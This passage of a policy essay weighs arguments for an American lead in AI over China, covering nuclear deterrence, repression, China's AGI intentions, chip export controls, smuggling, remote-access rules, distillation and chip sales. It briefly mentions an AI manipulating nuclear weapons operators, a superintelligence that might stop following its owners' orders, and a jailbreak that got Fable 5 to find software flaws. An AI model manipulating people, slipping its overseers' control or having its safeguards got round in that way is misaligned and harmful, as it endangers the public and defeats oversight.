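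The second is theft. Rendall and colleagues cite the argument that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner largely agrees, because he thinks American companies guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model. Chinese developers already stay close in large part by learning from American ones. If that continues, American research will speed up Chinese AI too, and the lead may never compound. A lead of months would therefore bring lasting power only if research were largely automated, production were fast and laboratories were well guarded.

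### Nuclear weapons and decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A nuclear-armed rival is the hardest case, because it can threaten to destroy the leader's cities even if it is behind on every other measure.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would pass the test. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Amodei, who is less certain, adds that AI might manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He says these things may turn out to be impossible, but that the stakes are too high to rely on that.

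Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The attacker has the harder task because it would have to disable nearly every weapon at once, on the first attempt and without a rehearsal. One surviving submarine can destroy many cities. Amodei generally replies to talk of countermeasures that they will work only with comparably powerful AI. This is persuasive for defence against hacking, where both sides rely on software, but less so for nuclear weapons, which a country can also protect by building more launchers, moving them about and keeping them off computer networks. Amodei does want democracies to harden their nuclear forces, but he doubts that anyone can know in advance which defences will hold.

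His better reply, in a footnote, is that a deterrent can work technically and still fail because an attacker may call the bluff. A government might not be willing to start a nuclear war over a swarm of drones, even one that could conquer it. Or a rival might take over a country through surveillance and propaganda without providing a clear moment for retaliation. Neither route requires finding the defender's submarines. But the attacker would be gambling that a nuclear power would accept defeat without retaliating, and it might well be wrong.

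The uncertainty helps the defensive version of the argument more than the offensive one. Even a small chance that China could neutralise America's deterrent is a good reason not to let China get years ahead. But a small chance that America could neutralise China's gives little reason to expect that an American lead would let Washington dictate to Beijing, because a president would need to be almost certain of success before trying. False confidence could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even when the fear is unfounded.

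Bauschard questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh nuclear weapons, industry and alliances. The claim that a lead would be decisive depends on the assumption that a machine far more intelligent than its owners would keep following their orders.

### Repression and the entente

Amodei and Anthropic argue that autocracies are limited today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove this limit. It could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, and a personal AI assistant could shape a citizen's opinions for years. Aschenbrenner adds that a robotic police force loyal to a single leader would end coups and uprisings, so a dictatorship could become permanent. Anthropic cites Xinjiang as an early case, where China already combines facial recognition, biometric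 data and monitored communications.

The fear is reasonable, but an American lead does little to prevent repression inside China. What the Chinese police can do depends on how good Chinese AI is, not on how much better American AI is. If American progress doubled while Chinese progress stayed the same, the lead would grow but Chinese surveillance would be just as effective. Amodei partly concedes this. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China, and that even a balance of power could leave the world divided into spheres where each autocracy represses its own people. Denying China chips would do more than a lead, because it limits how much surveillance software China can run, but Amodei doesn't think denial can work for more than a few years.

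A lead could do more for people outside China. It might stop other autocrats from buying Chinese surveillance systems, and it would make conquest harder. The worry about conquest assumes a government that represses its own people will also attack others, which is not always true. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the CCP intends, but he points to its threats against Taiwan as a reason not to take the chance.

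Amodei's entente is meant to turn a lead in AI into freedom within autocracies. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) quotes the central passage, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority (the stick). It would also share AI's benefits with countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy (the carrot), much as the Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s offered civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

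Corr supports the plan and applies it to China. Beijing would receive advanced AI goods and services only if it stopped its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and countries around the South China Sea. AI would then help Chinese citizens get past censorship and build a movement for democratic reform. He says this is possible if the democracies have a monopoly on the most powerful AI.

The entente strategy needs a larger and more durable lead than the other arguments do, and the democracies are nowhere near having one. A country that is half a year behind can refuse the entente's offer and have roughly the same technology half a year later. The offer also asks the CCP to accept something that could end its rule, and it might prefer to be poorer and stay in power. Amodei himself recalls that American policymakers expected free trade to liberalise China and were wrong. Tegmark, in *The AGI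 Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China", and Chinese leaders would probably understand it that way too. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic is more modest and hopes for leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

### Abuse by the leader's own government

Amodei ranks democracies second, after the CCP, among the actors he fears could use AI to seize or abuse power. Democracies have safeguards against turning the army and intelligence services on their own citizens, but those safeguards work partly because doing so requires many people to cooperate, and AI tools require very few.

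His rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. It forbids mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home outright. He doesn't think existing American law is enough. For example, the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and AI could then work out from the recordings what millions of citizens think. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. For autonomous weapons, he wants oversight that may involve branches of government other than the executive, so that a handful of people can't command a drone army alone.

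Critics doubt that these limits will arrive in time. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude through Palantir, a data company whose software US immigration authorities use to track down migrants. The Decoder finds no outright contradiction with Amodei's rules but thinks his products could strengthen autocracy at home. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, accuses him of handing a terrible power to the world's most lethal military. Amodei answers that he sees no way to defeat autocracies other than arming democracies, with limits.

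That may be right, but the limits are mostly proposals, and a lead does nothing to bring them about. The objection also gets stronger as the lead grows. Courts, voters and foreign rivals can still resist a government with a few months' advantage in hacking. A decisive advantage would leave that government with no effective foreign rivals, and if it had automated its police and army, it might have little to fear from voters either. So anyone who wants a decisive lead has to show that the American government could be trusted with it under any future president.

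### Whether China is racing

Much of the urgency in these arguments comes from the belief that China is trying to reach AGI first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, disputes this in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He says that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the race story is in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies.

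Chinese government documents give his view some support. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article by one of his co-authors. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine, and the government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, as a state-led push for AGI would require. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence.

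Some of the Americans who warn most loudly about Chinese competition in AI also stand to gain from those warnings. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in companies that would profit from a huge expansion of AI.

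Defenders of a lead can reasonably reply that the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) have all said they are pursuing AGI. Their spending is small by American standards. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this may reflect a shortage of chips and capital more than a lack of ambition. Transformer quotes Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who thinks that China's focus on spreading AI through industry suits its strengths, and that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese companies, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the shortage explains China's restraint, that restraint could end when the shortage does. In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that Beijing would "wake up" once it saw what AGI meant for national power; he did not claim that it was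 already racing.

A race also may not require a government plan. If the American race is mainly between companies, as Ó hÉigeartaigh says, Chinese companies could join it without orders from Beijing. Whatever China's plans for AGI, the case for first access to new hacking tools requires only that Chinese developers stay close to the frontier and that the state can use what they build, and both are true today.

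The case for seeking a decisive lead weakens much more. If Beijing mostly wants AI for its factories, the United States has less reason to fear that China will soon dominate the world, and less justification for seeking dominance first. Talk of a race could also help start one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of *Situational Awareness*, argues that Aschenbrenner's story makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. His prediction that Beijing will wake up is hard to disprove, because he can always say it hasn't happened yet, but it would be easier to confirm. If Beijing began gathering the country's scarce chips into a single state-directed project, that would be strong evidence that it had joined the race.

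## How China's AI is held back, and how well it works

US restrictions are partly responsible for China's shortage of AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted nearly everything a Chinese lab needs, from chipmaking machines to the American models it might learn from. The limits on machines have worked best, because few companies make them and a lithography machine the size of a bus is hard to smuggle. Chinese labs have got around the other limits often enough to stay about half a year behind American labs.

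### Machines and memory

To make a chip, a factory projects patterns of light onto silicon, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never allowed the company to ship one to China, so Chinese factories rely on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which use light of 193 nanometres. These can still make fairly advanced chips if the factory prints each layer in several passes, but every extra pass takes time and introduces errors, so the factory gets fewer working chips at a higher cost.

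The US export controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), revised the equipment rules a year later. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The processor has to read a model's parameters from memory for each word the model produces, so slow memory leaves a fast processor idle much of the time. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December rules are meant to delay China's advanced AI and impair its effort to build its own chip industry.

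Most of the important suppliers are not American, so Washington uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It has also pressed allies to adopt their own export controls, as Japan and the Netherlands did in 2023. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that supply chips, machines, minerals or capital for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia attended its first meeting. The group's declaration promises cooperation on secure supply chains but doesn't oblige members to refuse Chinese orders.

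Washington doesn't fully trust these partners either. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chips going to the Emirates, except for approved entities, and Israeli chip designers can't qualify for its "authorized" category. These restrictions may make partners more careful about where chips go, but they also make membership less attractive.

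The equipment controls have a large gap because a ban on new sales doesn't cover the many deep-ultraviolet machines China already owns. Those machines need spare parts and regular maintenance, so Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict servicing as well.

Chinese chip output is still small. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's between 2026 and 2027 also supports this. Kessler has an interest in showing that his controls work, and the forecast entered the debate largely through people who favour them. But Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who had no reason to flatter the US government, also said in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones.

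### Finished chips

BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by how much arithmetic they can do. It calls its measure total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

A multiply-accumulate operation is one multiplication and one addition, so the formula counts it as two operations. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives this figure.

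The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made some sense, because developers train frontier models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. But it also let Nvidia avoid the licence requirement by slowing the H100's connections, and the company sold the modified chip in China as the H800.

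| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 |
| October 2022: at least 4,800 and at least 600 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| October 2023: at least 4,800 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connections. A chip could now be controlled for having a TPP of at least 4,800, which JD Supra gives as the threshold for the main controlled category. The H800's TPP is more than three times that. A second test covers smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. Without this test, a seller could have split one powerful design into several small chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reported that the package was meant to close loopholes in the previous year's rules. BIS had already closed a geographical loophole in January 2023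 by extending the controls to Macau.

Chinese companies therefore had several months in 2023 to stock up on H800s. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370 but very fast memory, so it is much better at running models than at training them. Any numerical limit gives chipmakers a reason to design a chip that falls just below it. A limit on arithmetic alone also leaves out much of what matters for running models, which is one reason BIS later added memory to the list.

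### Smuggled chips

A company that can't get a licence can still buy chips through someone who hides their destination. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* reports that the Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

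The largest alleged case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. The Week's *Lutnick feels the heat over Nvidia scandal* reports that, according to records seen by The Wall Street Journal, Megaspeed arranged to buy nearly $12 billion worth of top Nvidia chips and redirect them to companies inside China in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed says it complies with the export rules. Investigators opened their inquiry in 2024 but asked Nvidia for its sales records only in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. No charges were public by 1 December 2026. Most of the account of how officials handled the case comes from unnamed sources, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

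Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced Nvidia chips reached China through 2025 despite the controls, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026). The range is wide, as one would expect for a concealed trade. The Megaspeed allegation suggests that the low estimate is too low. If a chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 to $40,000, $12 billion would buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips, so Megaspeed alone could have supplied more than the low estimate for the whole country. Even the low estimate is more than Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

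Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims to have found traces of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of chips, in the newest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. Before training, a developer fills a model with random starting values, and DePue says their pattern depends on the type of chip that generated them and is still detectable in the finished model. Other researchers can test the claim because he analysed published weights, but so far its only source is a post on X. The traces also wouldn't prove smuggling by themselves, because a chip rented in Malaysia would leave the same pattern as one smuggled into China.

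### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

Renting controlled chips was easier than smuggling them, and most lawyers thought it was legal. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 discussion, *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of this capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The Financial Times later reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on controlled chips in South-East Asia.

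The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November and filed it for publication the next day. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

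The threshold is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips that covered customers can use. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's large GB200 racks. Digitally linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings. Exporters have to check the data centre's own customers, and if the operator won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

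DeepSeek trained V3, its December 2024 model, on 2,048 H800s, which total about 32 million TPP. Renting that many chips abroad would now require a licence. But the threshold limits how much computing a customer can use at once, but not the total over time. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which 757 H100s, one chip below the threshold, could supply in about five months. The rule would have slowed V3's training but not prevented it. It matters more for today's frontier models, which need far more computing than V3 did.

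The rule also covers chips that travel through third countries, and chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. The new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. Factories have fewer ways to treat a powerful chip as uncontrolled, depending on where the chip's designer is based. BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

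BIS left some routes open. National Law Review interprets the rule as not covering data centres inside the United States, because their chips haven't been exported. Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google, so this gap matters in practice. The rule also exempts computing that data centres provide solely for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users. The exemption excludes systems that generate content, but the same chips can run both, so BIS will depend heavily on honest reporting. BIS will also review licence applications case by case, which lets the department approve them if it wants to. One test will be A201, a data centre due to open in Malaysia in 2027, which The New York Times reports will supply Nvidia computing to a Chinese technology giant.

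The rule's legal basis is shaky. BIS used to advise cloud companies that export regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It also lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act that would give it the power to regulate remote access, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. BIS now claims that part of the ban has existed since 2023, for data centres that devote more than half of their computing to a Chinese customer, and it urges companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable. A data centre operator with a large Chinese customer has a strong reason to challenge them in court, so Congress could make the control much safer from legal challenge by passing the bill.

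### Distillation

Distillation lets a lab with few chips avoid some of the work of training. Its engineers can train their model to copy a stronger model's answers, and they can also use the stronger model to grade their own model's answers. American companies generally don't sell access to their best models in China, so a Chinese lab needs accounts that hide who is using them to do this on a large scale.

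In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, few enough for each account to look like a busy customer's. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share might be enough to teach a model a narrow skill, but it can't explain how DeepSeek built its models.

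The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had already answered an earlier charge from OpenAI when *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model in September 2025. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that it had collected web pages containing answers from them. This account is plausible, but it covers only R1 and not what DeepSeek did later. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation a "back door" on which the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who says labs use it to avoid building their own data. These admissions are better evidence that the practice is common than the accusations from American companies, which have an interest in discrediting cheaper competitors.

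Distillation may help Chinese labs more than any one shipment of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without learning from American companies, which implies that such learning cuts the lag roughly in half, though not all of it is distillation, since it also includes published research and other channels. Distillation is hard to stop because any answers a company sells to the public could become training data, and the company can only look for suspicious patterns. The law is also unclear, and Anthropic wants Congress to state that distillation attacks are illegal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against them. Chip controls help a little, because a lab still needs a lot of computing power to train on the answers it collects.

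### Access to the models

The most direct control would be to deny foreigners all access to the best models. The Biden administration moved to do part of this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights, or parameters, of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

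On June 12, 2026, however, the government briefly went much further with one company, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it couldn't sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as a reversal of American policy.

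Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak that could get round Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that this didn't justify recalling such a widely used product. Only days earlier, Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks, so its complaint was about how officials had used such a power.

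The episode is weak evidence about containing China, because the order applied equally to a student in Shanghai and a bank in London. It does show that this kind of control can hurt American customers, who lose the model along with everyone else unless the company can check who they are. The government can enforce it overnight, without having to catch smugglers. Cutting off access would also stop Chinese labs from distilling new models, but they would keep the answers they had already collected.

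### Do Chinese labs feel the shortage?

People who run Chinese labs say that export controls on chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of being able to buy controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

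The executives are more believable than Chinese officials and state media, who more often call the controls futile and have an obvious reason to say so. The executives could be lobbying for looser rules or making excuses for being behind. But a founder who admits to a shortage also gives customers and investors a reason to go elsewhere, and Lin's forecast was not good for Alibaba. Their account also fits the small output of Chinese factories.

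DeepSeek's success in early 2025 seemed to prove the opposite. On 20 January the company released R1, a reasoning model that in its own tests was about level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's estimate that it had cost $5.6 million to train V3, the model on which it built R1. In its report on V3, the company calculated this figure by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

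The number covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek's report states, along with salaries and the price of buying the chips. Amodei argued at the time that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling several-fold each year, so a cheaper model some months behind the frontier was roughly what one should expect. DeepSeek trained V3 on American chips that were legal under the 2022 rule. Its success reflected badly on that rule but was little evidence about the stricter one that replaced it in 2023.

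R1 did show that a small team with a modest number of chips could get within a few months of the best American lab in reasoning, which many people in Washington had thought impossible. The controls prompted some of the ingenuity. To make up for the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. This impressive workaround recovered part of what the rule had taken away, but engineers with H100s didn't need it. DeepSeek still hadn't closed the remaining gap in 2026, when its V4 Pro was eight months behind by CAISI's estimate.

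DeepSeek's later experience suggests that it still needed Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Anthropic cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips the rules forbid it to have.

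This evidence doesn't show how far behind Chinese labs would be if the United States had never imposed controls. The labs have stayed roughly seven months behind since 2023, so the controls haven't visibly widened the gap. They may well have kept it from closing, since China has plenty of talent and electricity, and its labs keep going to great trouble to obtain the chips they lack. That would be a real effect, though it falls short of Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible".

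### The self-reliance objection

Critics argue that export controls will backfire. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Huawei then has guaranteed customers, money for research and thousands of engineers who find faults in its chips and write software for them. Scarcity also forces Chinese labs to use chips efficiently, as DeepSeek did. On this view, Washington gains a few years and then faces a competitor it can no longer influence.

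Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before they began, so selling it chips wouldn't have changed its mind. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and announced Made in China 2025, a plan to replace foreign technology, the following year. Anthropic points out that the state has spent heavily on the sector since then and that China's chipmakers are still far behind.

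This answers only part of the objection. The dates show what the state wanted, but ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, not the state, buy most of China's AI chips. As long as they could buy from Nvidia, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's less mature software. The controls left them little choice but to buy from Huawei, which no government plan had achieved. The executive whom Anthropic quotes dismissed the idea that imports would slow self-sufficiency, but he was also arguing for permission to import.

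The better reply is that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet. Its output is limited by a shortage of machines and memory, and more customers would not remove that limit. The objection is therefore strong against controlling only finished chips, which would give Chinese factories both a protected market and the tools to supply it. It is much weaker while the equipment controls hold. A government that has to concede something in a negotiation should therefore relax controls on chips before controls on machines, because a chip wears out or becomes obsolete within a few years, while a machine can make better chips for a decade or more.

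The argument about efficiency has a similar weakness. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it." If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a company with ten times as many chips gains ten times as much. DeepSeek also published many of its methods, so American labs could use them on larger clusters. The critics have a good case where a fixed level of ability is enough. A lab that needs half as many chips to build a competent hacking model can build one despite the controls, even if the best models are far more capable.

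### Signs that a control is failing

A strong Chinese model is by itself poor evidence of how well the controls work, because every big Chinese release briefly shrinks the measured lag. Officials can learn more by tracking the supply of what each control is meant to make scarce.

Chinese output is the best sign of whether the controls on chipmaking machines and memory are working. If Huawei's production rises above 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027 instead of falling to 2 per cent, or if a Chinese company starts making high-bandwidth memory in large quantities, the equipment controls are failing and the self-reliance objection becomes much stronger. For finished chips, the best sign is the price on the Chinese black market. Smugglers charge for risk and scarcity, so if a banned chip costs little more in Shenzhen than in California, the ban is having very little effect.

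Leaks also appear in trade statistics. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips after the rules tightened in the early 2020s, out of proportion to the size of their economies. The November rule names all four, along with Brazil. If a country outside the list suddenly imports far more chips than its own companies can use, the trade has probably moved there. Licences deserve the same attention, because BIS could approve so many data centres under case-by-case review that the rule on rented computing has no practical effect.

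Distillation is harder to observe. One clue would be Chinese models that copy the strengths of a particular American model soon after its release but do badly on private tests, as DeepSeek's V4 Pro did. If they began to do equally well on private tests while computing power stayed scarce in China, chips would matter less than the policy assumes.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips could be the clearest evidence of how much power the chip controls give the United States. Chinese technology companies still want the chips enough to rent them abroad and, if the allegations are right, to buy them from smugglers. If those companies began to turn down Nvidia's best chips at an ordinary price, without pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips, the United States would have lost most of that power.

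## Whether to sell chips to China: the commercial arguments

Nvidia and its allies in government say that selling AI chips to China helps the United States stay ahead, because China is less dangerous as a customer that relies on American technology than as a competitor that has learned to do without it. President Trump accepted this argument twice in 2025, first for the H20 and then for the much stronger H200. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies, but Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

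### The sellers' case

Developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, the company's own software platform, and much of the world's AI code is written for it. A lab that switches to Huawei has to rewrite and retest that code for Huawei's less mature software. If Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei's platform has fewer users to improve it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to sell the Chinese enough chips to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. According to the summary in Radar Online's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's Boast* (2026), Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, likewise thinks access to the Chinese market keeps customers dependent and gives China less reason to develop competing products.

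Sellers also argue that revenue from chips sold to China would help pay for the next generation, since each new generation costs billions of dollars to design. Huang estimated in 2025 that the Chinese market would soon be worth $50 billion a year.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, worried most about Huawei. He argued that if Washington kept Nvidia out of China, Huawei would have the whole market to itself and could use the profits to compete with American companies everywhere else. He wanted to sell China chips that were behind the frontier, to take customers from Huawei without giving away the best technology. Nvidia made a similar argument in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), where a spokesperson claimed that a complete ban had harmed American security and helped only foreign competitors. Trump argued similarly on 20 November 2026, telling reporters,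 "And if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He wanted China to get only "older chips", and said he would also accept selling none.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, also argues in *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) that the American ban served Beijing's aims. It says China's government mainly wants to support its own chipmakers, and so would rather have Chinese companies buy domestic chips, even inferior ones.

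### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration started requiring a licence for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In practice this was a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The government reversed the decision in July. In August, Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that Nvidia would receive licences and give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, according to Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*, a Greek news report.

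Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had found Lutnick's "addicted" remark insulting. In September, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. ITIF describes this as a ban on Nvidia's products in general, which goes further than the original report. Huang said he was disappointed, and that a company can serve a market only if the country wants it to.

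The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, being almost six times as powerful, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposes the sales. (Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the H100, H200 and H20.) Trump approved exports in December 2025, with 25 per cent of each sale going to the US government. Within days, Sacks said that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Yet by the end of the month, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of the chips at about $27,000 each, nearly three times the 700,000 that Nvidia had in stock.

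Both governments then limited the trade. The American rule of January 2026 capped exports to China at 50 per cent of US sales volume, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sellers also have to certify that exports won't delay deliveries to American customers. Around the same time, Beijing asked some companies to pause their orders while it decided how many domestic chips each buyer would also have to take, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*. Nvidia asked for full payment in advance, presumably to avoid another loss if either government changed its policy.

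A lack of American licences doesn't explain why sales stayed low. The Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 chips by May, yet Nvidia sold only $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company had stopped these shipments and expected none in future. She gave no reason. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

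*Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by the Georgetown University research group ETO, describes a disagreement among Chinese commentators. One camp wants to buy the best chips available so that Chinese AI doesn't fall further behind, and another puts independence first. The companies' orders in December put them in the first camp, while the government seems to have moved towards the second. The missing orders are therefore more likely due to pressure from Beijing than to a loss of commercial interest.

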